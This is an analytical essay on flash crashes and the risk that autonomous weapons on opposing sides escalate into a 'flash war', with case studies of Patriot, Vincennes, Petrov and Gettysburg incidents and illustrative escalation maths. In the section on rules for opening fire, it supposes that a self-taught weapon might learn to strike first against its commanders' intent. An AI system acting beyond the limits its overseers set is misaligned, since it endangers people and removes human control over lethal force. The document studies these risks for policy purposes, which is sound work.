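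Exchanges can also cancel trades made at plainly mistaken prices, as they did after the crash. But the risk of cancellation gives people a reason not to buy during a crash, when buying would help to stop it. The exchanges therefore adopted clearer rules about how far off a price must be before they cancel a trade.

The last safeguard checks orders before they reach the exchange. ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) described how a panel advising the two regulators considered making brokers block orders above a maximum size or too far from the current price. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers with direct access to an exchange to have such controls. These controls limit the size of the first shock, while trading halts and price bands interrupt the rounds that follow.

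### How they have performed

Checks on orders failed in their first large test. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes because a technician had forgotten to copy new code to a server. The firm's system did not record that orders were complete and kept resending them. Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value. The rule requiring these checks was already in force, but it relied on each firm to carry them out, and the SEC later penalised Knight for inadequate controls.

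The most severe test of the price bands came on 24 August 2015, when US shares fell sharply at the opening after a slump in China. The fall did not trigger the market-wide halt, but SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 securities. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like shares themselves. The pauses prevented trades at a penny, but they also made it harder to value the funds. Traders work out what a fund is worth from the shares inside it, and they could not do so while some of those shares were paused or had not yet opened. Some funds therefore sold for far less than their holdings were worth. Safeguards can thus interact badly even when each pause is sensible for the share concerned.

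The market-wide halt was finally tested in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when it stopped trading on four days. It worked as designed, and the absurd prices of 2010 did not recur. But on the first of those days, 9 March, the S&P 500 closed lower than it had been when the halt began. A halt can interrupt feedback, but it could not change the fact that investors had good reason to think companies were worth less.

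A closer parallel to 2010 came in Europe on 2 May 2022. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it but let the remaining $189 billion through to a program designed to sell it gradually over the day. The trader could dismiss a pop-up list of warnings without reading them all. The program sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. These sales caused a flash crash in which Sweden's main share index briefly fell by about 8%, then recovered most of the loss.

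These cases suggest that the safeguards limit the damage from flash crashes but do not prevent them. Kirilenko and colleagues mention the sudden swing in US government bonds on 15 October 2014 and suggest that such events may be a normal feature of automated markets.

### What made recovery possible

The E-mini, which recovered first, traded only on the Chicago exchange. When the exchange paused it, every trader had to stop at once, including those who would have gained by continuing. Shares and funds, which had the worst prices of the day, traded on many exchanges, and a pause on one did not bind the others. The later price bands apply on all exchanges at once for this reason, though the comparison does not prove that a single exchange would have protected shares and funds. A halt needs an authority that all participants have to obey, and two hostile armies have no such authority over them.

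At least some of the losses could also be reversed, because a trade is an entry in a record, and an exchange can delete it and return the money and the shares. The exchanges used this power narrowly in 2010. An investor who sold at 60% below the earlier price got the shares back, but one who sold at 55% below did not. Knight Capital bore nearly all of its losses in 2012 because the exchanges let most of its trades stand.

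Finally, the market had an earlier price to return to. The companies in the S&P 500 had the same factories, customers and debts at 2:45 as at 2:32, so anyone who knew roughly what they were worth could make money by buying their shares cheaply. These buyers did not have to cooperate or trust each other, and each purchase pushed the price back up. In March 2020 there was no such price to return to, and the S&P 500 did not regain its February high until August.

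## How autonomous weapons could set each other off

Autonomous weapons on two sides could start shooting at each other because of one false reading. The exchange would repeat the same five steps:

1. A sensor on one side picks something up.
2. Software classifies it as hostile.
3. A rule written in advance permits fire.
4. The weapon shoots.
5. A sensor on the other side picks up the shot, and the steps begin again there.

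Altmann and Sauer gave an example in 2017. Two states in a severe crisis think war could break out, and each has a swarm close to the other's. One swarm's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame. The swarm has a split second to dodge the supposed rocket or shoot back. If it waits and the attack is real, the enemy may destroy it before it fires, which strategists call a "use them or lose them" situation.

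### From a glint to an exchange of fire

In 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported American missile launches because their computers mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for rocket engines. An enemy can also cause false readings on purpose. Scientific American lists decoys and fake GPS signals among the ways to do this, and a third country that wanted the two sides to fight could use them too.

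The software then has to classify the reading, and nearly all readings are harmless. Suppose a program recognises every real launch and mistakes only one harmless flash in 10,000 for a launch. If one flash in a million comes from a real launch, the program will still raise about 100 false alarms for every true one. Better training data would help, but there is hardly any. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that developers would have to use simulated nuclear attacks to train software to detect real ones. Developers of swarms have the same problem, since nobody has published recordings of two autonomous swarms fighting.

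A second sensor, or another look half a second later, would probably rule out most glints. But the designers may think that half a second is too long to wait.

Whether an alarm leads to a shot depends on a rule that people wrote in advance, for a situation they had to imagine. A strict rule lets a weapon fire only after the enemy has fired. A looser one also lets it fire at something that seems about to attack, so a single flash can make it fire. Commanders may not know which rule their weapon follows. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, notes that AlphaGo, a program that taught itself to play the board game Go, developed strategies that experts found utterly foreign. A weapon that learned in a similar way might learn to strike first, even though its commanders never intended it to.

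Once the weapon has fired, the rocket is real, and the other swarm's software is right to classify it as hostile. A single false reading can therefore start an exchange in which every weapon on both sides then works as its designers intended. Better sensors would make false starts rarer, but they would not slow down an exchange that had already begun, and might even speed it up by detecting every shot.

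The other side cannot tell that the shot was a mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that errors in a military setting can look like deliberate acts. The second swarm's sensors record a rocket but not the glint that prompted it. When that swarm returns fire, the first swarm's alarm seems to have been correct. Investigators on each side would later find recordings in which the other side appears to have attacked first.

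In Scientific American, the roboticist Noel Sharkey imagines Russia's border with Europe in 2040, where a sensor fault makes a robot tank shoot down an airliner. The fault also puts the tanks into a "confrontation mode", in which they advance on the border, and NATO's weapons respond in less than ten seconds. This could happen only if someone had built an army in which one faulty tank could make all the others advance. The glint scenario is more plausible because it doesn't require such a design.

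### Why a crisis makes it worse

Altmann and Sauer argue more broadly that autonomous weapons undermine crisis stability. Both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War, some caused by sunlight and at least one by a training tape loaded by accident. Each time, people were able to check the warning and hold back because missiles took minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. If two swarms were a few hundred metres apart, people would have no time to check.

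Altmann and Sauer also expect autonomous weapons to make a deliberate first strike more tempting. Swarms are cheap, put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk, and can come from many directions at once, so defending against them is harder than attacking with them. If each side knows the other is tempted, each has a reason to loosen its rules for opening fire. When tensions are high, software could then start a fight over a glint it would have ignored in calmer times.

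The "use them or lose them" argument is weaker for drone swarms. If drones are cheap, and a swarm keeps working after it has lost some of them, as Altmann and Sauer also say, then a side can accept a few losses while it checks whether an attack is real. The argument fits weapons that are few, expensive and easy to destroy, but it fits a swarm only if the enemy could destroy most of it at once.

### Why armies might hand over the decision anyway

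Waiting for a person to respond can be fatal. Wired's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020) describes armoured vehicles that detect an incoming rocket-propelled grenade and fire at it before the crew notices it. Leys makes the same point about the Phalanx, the defensive gun on US warships. He adds that autonomy is both a cause and an effect of faster warfare, because each side's faster weapons give the other a reason to automate.

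Suppose two navies each take 10 seconds to check a target. If one cuts its check to 5 seconds, it will usually fire first, so the other cuts its check too. Neither then has an advantage, and both have half as much time to notice a mistake. Each still has the same reason to cut its check further, and the cuts stop only when a navy fears its own errors more than the enemy's speed.

In March 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, except against things "that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber attacks. But he admitted that a competitor might be more willing to delegate to machines, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete.

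Militaries also have reasons to hold back. An army that releases weapons it cannot predict may lose its own soldiers first. Gizmodo, summarizing Scharre's 2016 report on operational risk, mentions "mass fratricide", in which a fault or a hack turns many weapons on friendly forces at once. Altmann and Sauer accept that this danger encourages armies to keep people involved. Horowitz adds that militaries are often conservative about new technology, and that many warnings are based on the assumption that uncertainty will make leaders reckless, when it could just as well make them careful.

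Horowitz's article is mainly about nuclear forces, where he thinks it is too early for an empirical assessment. He expects states that trust their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI. A mistake with a patrol drone seems less serious, so a government that would never automate its nuclear missiles might automate its drones without much debate. Horowitz also expects people to overrate a new technology at first and so overlook its errors. If he is right, the most dangerous time may be soon after armies first deploy these weapons.

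### Why nobody can fully test the clash beforehand

An army can test its own weapons as often as it likes, but how an exchange unfolds also depends on the enemy's software. That software is secret, because anyone who knew it could work out how to defeat it. Chiodo and Müller give the example of two self-driving cars from different companies that meet head-on. One is programmed to veer left and the other to veer right, so they crash, although each program is sensible on its own. Unlike opposing weapons, the cars share traffic laws and have makers who want them to avoid each other.

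Armies do have one advantage over the Amazon booksellers. Chiodo and Müller note that states know who their opponents are, while many civilian programs interact with programs their owners have never heard of. An army can use intelligence to guess how the enemy's weapons behave and rehearse against that guess, though the rehearsal is less useful if the guess is wrong.

Even a single swarm is hard to predict. Hälterlein (2025) writes in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* that the same computer simulation can produce drastically different results depending on the swarm's initial state. A swarm's behaviour comes from many drones reacting to one another, so a small local change can have a large overall effect. Weather and faulty parts make real swarms even less predictable. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote in 2016 that it would be hard to know beforehand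 whether a swarm's adaptive responses would help or harm a mission.

Proving that an error is rare also takes many trials. An army would need about 300,000 realistic encounters without a false shot to be 95% confident that a weapon fires by mistake in fewer than one encounter in 100,000. By the time it had finished, the enemy would probably have updated its software. Leys argues that such updates will keep uncertainty about rival weapons from shrinking with experience, because lessons from two old systems may not apply to their successors.

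He also argues that a perfectly predictable weapon would be easy for a more adaptable enemy to beat. That is true of tactics, but an army can still set limits that hold whatever the enemy does, such as how many shots a weapon carries and where it may fire, and leave the rest unpredictable. Testing can therefore show the limits of what one side's weapons will do, but not how a particular clash would go.

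### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they happen often. A system is prone to them if it is both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled one, each step follows so quickly from the last that a failure spreads before anyone can understand it. Perrow saw no good way to manage both at once, because tight coupling requires central control, while complexity requires people on the spot to be free to improvise.

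Two hostile swarms fit this description well. Their sensors link them into one system, although nobody designed the whole or is in charge of it. They differ from the nuclear plants that Perrow studied because each side is trying to make the other's half fail.

However, the theory does not predict how often normal accidents will happen, whether every year or every thousand years. It is also hard to refute, since a long run without accidents may only mean that one has not happened yet. A rival school studies "high reliability organisations", such as the crews of aircraft carriers, which run complex and dangerous technology with few serious accidents. They train constantly, use backup systems and encourage staff to report mistakes.

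*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that accidents also happen because militaries buy and develop software badly. One of its examples is the navigation system of the USS John S. McCain, a destroyer that collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. If this explanation is right, militaries can prevent some accidents by improving how they buy and develop software.

Such habits can reduce one side's false shots. They help less once the other side has responded, because high reliability depends on people sharing information about errors, and enemies don't do that. Altmann and Sauer also use civilian examples, such as the book prices and the flash crash, to argue that runaway interactions between programs already happen regularly. Those cases show that such loops can occur, but not how often they would occur between autonomous weapons.

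### A worked example

The numbers that follow are an illustration and not an estimate, because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that six hostile systems see each shot, and that each of them answers with probability 0.2. A shot then provokes 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 further shots on average, so the feedback gain is 1.2. If each round takes 2 seconds and people need 60 seconds to stop the fighting, there is time for 30 rounds. Counting the false shot itself, the expected total is

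1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + … + 1.2³⁰ = (1.2³¹ − 1)/0.2 ≈ 1,400 shots.

If each system responds with probability 0.1 instead, the gain is 0.6, and the formula for a fading disturbance, 1/(1 − g), gives an expected total of 2.5. Halving the probability therefore reduces the expected total by a factor of more than 500. Even with the higher gain, the expected total is only about 32 if people step in after 20 seconds.

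The average of 1,400 shots combines two very different outcomes. If the systems respond independently, there is a 26% chance that none of the six answers the first shot (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26), and many other exchanges die out after a handful of shots. Only about 37% escalate, and those average roughly 3,900 shots within the minute. An army could therefore see a few false shots come to nothing and wrongly conclude that its rules were safe.

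Systems that run the same software may not respond independently. In the extreme case, either all six fire or none do. The average is still 1.2 replies per false shot, but four in five false shots provoke no reply and one in five provokes six at once.

Real exchanges would also run into physical limits. Two swarms with 400 shots between them cannot fire 1,400, and growth slows down well before the last shot. Suppose that there are 1,000 drones in total and that each can fire only once, so every reply leaves fewer drones able to answer. An equation that epidemiologists use for outbreaks gives the share z of drones that will have fired by the end:

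z = 1 − e^(−1.2z), so z ≈ 0.31.

An exchange that escalated would therefore end after about 310 shots, even if nobody intervened. Losses also curb escalation. If fighting reduces the number of systems that detect each shot from six to five, the gain drops to exactly 1, and with four it is 0.8. Range limits the exchange to weapons close enough to detect and hit each other, unless the software calls in others from further away. Even with these limits, 310 shots across a border within a few minutes would be a serious incident.

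A false shot can be very unlikely in any one encounter and still be likely over time. If the chance is one in 100,000 per encounter, the chance of at least one false shot in 100,000 encounters is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%.

Two forces whose drones came within range of each other 300 times a day would reach 100,000 encounters in about 11 months. If 37% of false shots start a runaway exchange, as in the higher-gain example, the chance of at least one such exchange in that time is about 30%. This result depends heavily on the assumed error rate. At one false shot per ten million encounters, the chance of any false shot over the same period is only 1%.

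### Where the loop could run

A runaway exchange needs several conditions at the same time:

- Both sides have weapons that may fire at each other without approval. Altmann and Sauer accept that the loop does not arise against an enemy without autonomous weapons.
- The weapons can detect and hit each other.
- Their rules let them answer a single shot, or a sign that one is coming.
- Each shot provokes about one more on average, or more than one.
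- The rounds are too fast for people to interrupt.

Armed drones at close range could meet all of these conditions. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 50 metres in 2 seconds, the length of a round in the example. The technology is developing quickly, though much of the information comes from manufacturers. Hälterlein reports that at least eleven states had announced military swarm programmes by 2021. In May 2021, Israel used a swarm in Gaza to search for targets and relay information, but a swarm that only searches cannot start the loop. In 2024, Germany said that it would send Ukraine 4,000 HX-2 attack drones, which their manufacturer says can form swarms. These examples do not show that any two enemies have swarms with permission to fire at each other.

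Missile defences react just as fast, but their gain is usually close to zero because an interceptor gives the enemy nothing new to shoot at. The danger comes from exceptions, such as a defence that automatically fires back at the source of an attack, or a climbing interceptor that enemy radar might mistake for an attacking missile.

Cyber operations could be faster than any physical weapon, and range hardly limits them. Cyber attack was also one of the few areas in which Work was willing to let machines act alone. But each attack needs a weakness in the target's software, and if people have to find these weaknesses beforehand, each side will soon run out of ways to reply. Software that finds new weaknesses by itself would remove that limit. Attackers also hide their identity, so an automatic reply might hit an uninvolved country and bring it into the conflict. States keep their autonomous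 cyber programmes secret, so it is hard to say how near this is. Leys wrote in 2018 that autonomous cyber defences were hypothetical, classified or both.

One objection to the idea of a flash war is that the flight time of weapons, rather than the speed of decisions, often sets the pace. Automation therefore speeds up fighting much less between distant enemies with long-range missiles than between drones at close range. Suppose each side waits for the enemy's weapon to land before it replies, so that a round lasts as long as the decision and the flight together. If a missile flies for 30 minutes, cutting the decision from 5 minutes to 1 second shortens the round from 35 minutes to about 30. If a drone reaches its target in 2 seconds, cutting the decision from 10 seconds to a tenth of a second shortens the round from 12 seconds to about 2.

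Satellites can detect the heat of a missile launch, so an automatic system could fire back while the first missile was still climbing, and two such systems could go through several rounds before anything hit the ground. A long flight does not slow the exchange by itself, but it gives people time to compare data from different sensors before they fire back. They have good reason to use that time if enough of their own forces would survive the strike.

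The time they have depends on distance as well as speed. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour because it crosses a large part of the globe. Scientific American reports that the United States has tested a hypersonic aircraft at about 21,000 kilometres per hour. At that speed, a weapon launched from 1,000 kilometres away would arrive in under three minutes.

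## What human supervision can and cannot stop

A person who supervises a weapon is part of the weapon system, and that supervision can fail in several ways. The screen may show wrong information, or the person may misread it. A sound judgement may take longer than the situation allows. The person may have no way to stop an attack that has begun, or jamming may cut the link to the weapon. Most of the evidence on these failures comes from air defence, where people have supervised automated weapons for decades.

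### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot crew that killed two British airmen had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, puts the shot at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a day earlier than Scharre's paper does. The battery's computer displayed the returning Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars) coming straight at the battery. The computer classified objects partly by flight path, and its criteria, which covered the many such missiles available worldwide and not just the known threat from Iraq, also fitted a Tornado descending to land.

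The crew did check whether the Tornado was friendly by sending it an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. It didn't answer, probably because its transponder had lost power without alerting the airmen. But the computer had already counted the missing answer as a sign of a missile, so the check gave the crew no new evidence. They had little other information, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and they followed the rules for self-defence. Their error was to accept the computer's misclassification, which was based on criteria that people had chosen.

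After this accident, commanders wanted a second check before anything fired. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist who led the Army's research into the two accidents, describes how units kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused the machine error, a false missile track. The human error followed when an officer at the battalion's command post, who only wanted to prepare, gave the order to "ready". Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile and homed in on a Navy F/A-18 instead.

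Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that humans were in the loop in both shootdowns. By Hawley's account, that is wrong for the second, because nobody decided to fire. Having several people watching did not help, because operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

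Friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and nine engagements of Iraqi missiles. The system shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights. Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, including those two, so nearly one in five was a mistake. Crews who judged the system by how rarely it raised a false alarm would have trusted it far too much at the moment of firing.

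### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had more time and better data. On 3 July 1988 they shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. It had taken off at 10:17 a.m., and the Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988* puts the decision to fire at 10:24:22, about seven minutes later. The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats during those minutes.

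The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Aegis tracked the airliner correctly, but the official inquiry found that the crew misread the data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The crew concluded that the aircraft was descending towards the ship at a fighter's speed, when it was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor.

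They also misidentified the airliner. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that an operator picked up a military identification signal from a plane on the ground and attached it to the airliner taking off. Aegis also detected the airliner's civilian signal, but Iranian military aircraft were known to send both. The officer in charge of air defence had a sailor check the published flight schedule, but the sailor didn't find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved a change of time zone and the flight was late.

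The ship's warnings were of little use. International investigators found that seven of them went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive (UPI, 1988). The airliner's silence then seemed to confirm that it was hostile.

The inquiry's findings conflict with the claim by The Forge, an Australian military website, that Aegis itself identified the airliner as a fighter. The system's designers do share some of the blame, because the ship's large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Somebody had to compare successive altitude readings in the middle of a battle. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon promised afterwards to change the displays and test operators psychologically. A program that read the altitude directly would not have made this particular mistake. The extra minutes did not save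 the airliner because the crew spent them gathering evidence that they then misread.

### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

The best evidence that a person can stop a machine's error is the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. He was on duty just after midnight on 26 September 1983 when the Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of five American nuclear missiles. A siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch", and the system gave the alert its highest confidence rating. Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

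The machine misread sunlight as missile launches. Petrov made no error, but Horowitz and colleagues report that he put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. By his own account, he decided within about five minutes. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Unlike the Patriot crew, he had evidence beyond what the computer had used.

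Much of this story depends on Petrov's memory, and there is no public inquiry to check it against. Petrov had no power to launch anything. His job was to warn Soviet leaders, who might have doubted the alarm themselves. Another officer in his place might have passed the alarm on. The Soviet military was also relying on human judgement three weeks earlier when, as *Army of None* describes, it shot down an airliner that had strayed into its airspace, killing 269 people.

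### What experiments say about automation bias

Automation bias leads people both to miss what a machine misses and to do what it wrongly recommends. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested both in a simulated flight task. Some student volunteers watched gauges with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and others watched without one. Those with the aid noticed only about 59% of the events it failed to report, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, its users followed it about two-thirds of the time, although their training and the gauges contradicted it.

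*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a more recent experiment using a security task, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft. Some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make an operator more likely to trust AI too much, though the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

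Neither experiment tested serving air defence crews or put participants under fire. Soldiers know more about their equipment than students do, but they have more to lose by waiting. The percentages therefore cannot predict how often a Patriot crew would accept a false alarm, though they support the idea that the crews of 2003 behaved as people ordinarily do.

Organisations can also overcorrect. After the second Patriot accident, the US Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight, but luckily no more Iraqi missiles came.

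### What training and organisation change

Hawley thinks that supervising an automatic weapon is harder than operating a manual one. The operator has to stay alert while almost nothing happens, then immediately understand an unusual situation. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators' skills also fade because the machine does the work. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

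Patriot made supervision even harder. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among ordinary aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely. Yet the automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army also reduced its crews' experience and training, and drilled them in routine procedures. Hawley had described the likely problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. An Army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003.

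The Navy gave Aegis crews finer control. Scharre, who visited an Aegis training centre for *Army of None*, describes how a captain can write rules for particular kinds of threat and choose which threats the system may attack automatically. Crews test these rules first, and a key in the ship's command centre can block all firing. Much of the human judgement therefore happens in advance, when there is time for it, but the crew must also understand the rules well enough to notice when they no longer fit the situation. This seems better than Patriot's arrangement, but no study has compared the two systems' error rates under similar conditions.

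A better arrangement did not prevent another Aegis accident. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea. One destroyed a jet seconds after its crew ejected, and the other passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet. The ship had the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025).

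Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the investigation. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks, and the data link between ships and jets had been down for about three hours that evening. The link was working again, but badly, when the ship fired. The ship's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and somebody labelled the two jets "unknown". The crew mistook one for an anti-ship missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer responsible did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

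Most of the causes were organisational. The Gettysburg and its aircraft carrier had been apart for nearly 60% of their time at sea. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites a lack of joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough. A key that blocks firing only helps if someone realises in time that they need to turn it.

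Training helps people question a machine. Since 2003 the Army has taught Patriot crews that the system can be wrong and how to check its classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. He does not oppose automation, because a crew that checked every target could not cope with a large salvo of missiles. He wants crews to know from experience when to trust the system, but gaining that experience takes longer than Army careers and courses usually allow.

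### Would a person in the loop stop a flash war?

None of these cases involved automated weapons on two sides escalating against each other. The aircraft were friendly or civilian and did not shoot back, and the missile launches reported to Petrov were a false alarm. The closest to a two-sided case is a third Patriot incident in 2003, when the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The cases also overstate how often supervision fails, because an operator's correct decision to hold fire seldom leads to an inquiry.

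These cases are still enough to reject the claim that a person in the loop reliably prevents escalation. A person approved the shot at the Tornado with one minute to decide, and the shot at the airliner with seven. More time helps only if the person also has independent evidence and is willing to use it.

Supervisors in a flash war would also face a different task. Petrov and the Patriot crews had to judge whether an attack was real. Between two swarms, every shot after the first false alarm is real, so a supervisor who corrected every software mistake would still approve the replies. To stop the exchange, somebody would have to hold fire while under real attack, and none of these cases tested whether a supervisor would do that.

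The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that human involvement may only delay escalation, not prevent it. In its scenario, commanders learn from an AI system that Russian tanks are crossing into NATO territory, and they have minutes to choose among the responses the system proposes. They have no time to verify the report or consult their plans, so they rely on the system. If both sides are in this position, each attack that one side approves pushes the other to approve its next attack faster.

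Whether a supervisor stops an exchange or merely slows it depends on how often the supervisor refuses. In the earlier worked example, each shot provoked 1.2 replies on average. If people refuse a share r of those replies, the gain becomes

1.2 × (1 − r), which is below one only if r is greater than one-sixth.

If people refuse one reply in ten, the gain is still 1.08, so the exchange slows but does not die out by itself. If they refuse one in four, the gain falls to 0.9 and the expected total is ten shots. These numbers are again illustrative, and real refusals would not be independent. Frightened crews might approve every reply, or one order from headquarters might stop all replies.

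Delay still has some value. If each approval adds 20 seconds to a two-second round, 30 rounds take 11 minutes instead of one. That could give a government enough time to telephone the other side or order its forces to hold fire. But the Gettysburg case is a reason not to assume it would, because almost five minutes passed there without a ceasefire order. At two seconds per round, that is enough time for nearly 150 rounds, five times as many as in the worked example.

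A person on the loop can intervene only while the communications link works. If jamming cuts it, the weapon does whatever its designers chose in advance. The enemy can disable a weapon designed to stop when it loses the link, but if the weapon is designed to carry on, the supervisor loses the power to halt it just when the fighting is most intense. Ukraine's target lock lets a weapon carry on against a single target that a person has already picked. If a swarm with permission to return fire were also designed to carry on, jamming would remove supervision from the whole exchange.

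Removing human supervisors does not necessarily make runaway escalation likely, either. The battery that shot down the F/A-18 fired automatically, and the incident ended there because no enemy weapon fired back. Removing supervisors speeds up each round of an exchange and removes the chance that someone will refuse to fire, but the other conditions for a runaway exchange still have to hold. It also removes human mistakes like those on the Vincennes. How much the gain rises depends on what the supervisors were doing before. If they approved nearly every reply, as crews trained to trust the system might, removing them would mainly make the exchange faster.

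## Whether a clash between machines would become a war, or a nuclear war

A runaway exchange between two swarms could end within minutes and leave nothing worse than a few hundred wrecked drones. It would lead to nuclear war only if the machines started shooting, two governments went to war over it, and one of them used nuclear weapons. Software alone could start the shooting in seconds. As far as is publicly known, going to war and using nuclear weapons still require decisions by people, who are slower than software.

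The chances of these steps multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a serious exchange of fire between machines has a one in ten chance of happening in a given year, that one such exchange in 20 leads to war, and that one such war in 50 turns nuclear. The yearly chance of nuclear war by this path is then

1/10 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 1/10,000.

A severe crisis would raise all three chances, because commanders loosen their rules for opening fire, leaders expect an attack, and nuclear forces go on alert. If each chance triples, their product rises 27-fold, to about 1 in 370. An average over many calm years is therefore a poor guide to the danger in the few weeks when it is greatest.

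### From an exchange of fire to a war

Two sets of autonomous weapons can start shooting at each other without anyone making a decision that day, because people wrote the rules for opening fire months earlier. A war, however, needs many new decisions. Somebody has to send more ships and aircraft, call up troops, move ammunition and choose new targets, which takes at least hours and usually days, and leaders can stop at any of these points. The main exception is a border where both sides have already placed large numbers of weapons and allowed the software to call in more. Fighting there could grow to the size of a battle before a minister heard about it.

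States have often avoided going to war over deadly mistakes. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union for shooting down a Korean airliner in 1983, and Iran did not widen its fighting with the United States after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

Leaders may find it easier still to overlook the loss of machines. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump prepared retaliatory strikes but called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Both governments could use the same argument after a flash war that destroyed only drones, but not if the drones had sunk a ship with 200 sailors on board.

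Pre-emptive wars, which begin because one side expects an imminent attack, have also been rare. In a 1995 article, *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. That is good evidence against the idea that tension alone makes armies attack, but one of the three was among the worst wars in history. Leaders also had days or weeks to think in all three cases, so the record is a weaker guide to a crisis in which machines have already started shooting.

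Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, adds that armed forces want weapons that work and that they control. He also argues, citing Reiter's 2025 book *Untied Hands*, that leaders like to keep their options open during a conflict. Leaders who let software decide whether to escalate give up one of those options.

### Will armies automate enough for this to happen?

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war, doubts that war will ever be fought at machine speed. Lindsay (2023) argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that commercial AI does well because of the institutions around it. Companies have plenty of data, many chances to practise, and laws that they and their customers mostly obey. War is confusing, infrequent and lawless by comparison. An army that wants its AI to work therefore needs more procedures and more people to run them, and will tend to use AI where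 conditions are orderly. On this view, AI changes what people in an army do more than it replaces them.

His main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan of the 1980s to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from the panel advising on its computers. He argued that programmers would have to make assumptions about missiles and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions. Military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Programmers had flown by helicopter to Navy ships to fix software, and trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile battle of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

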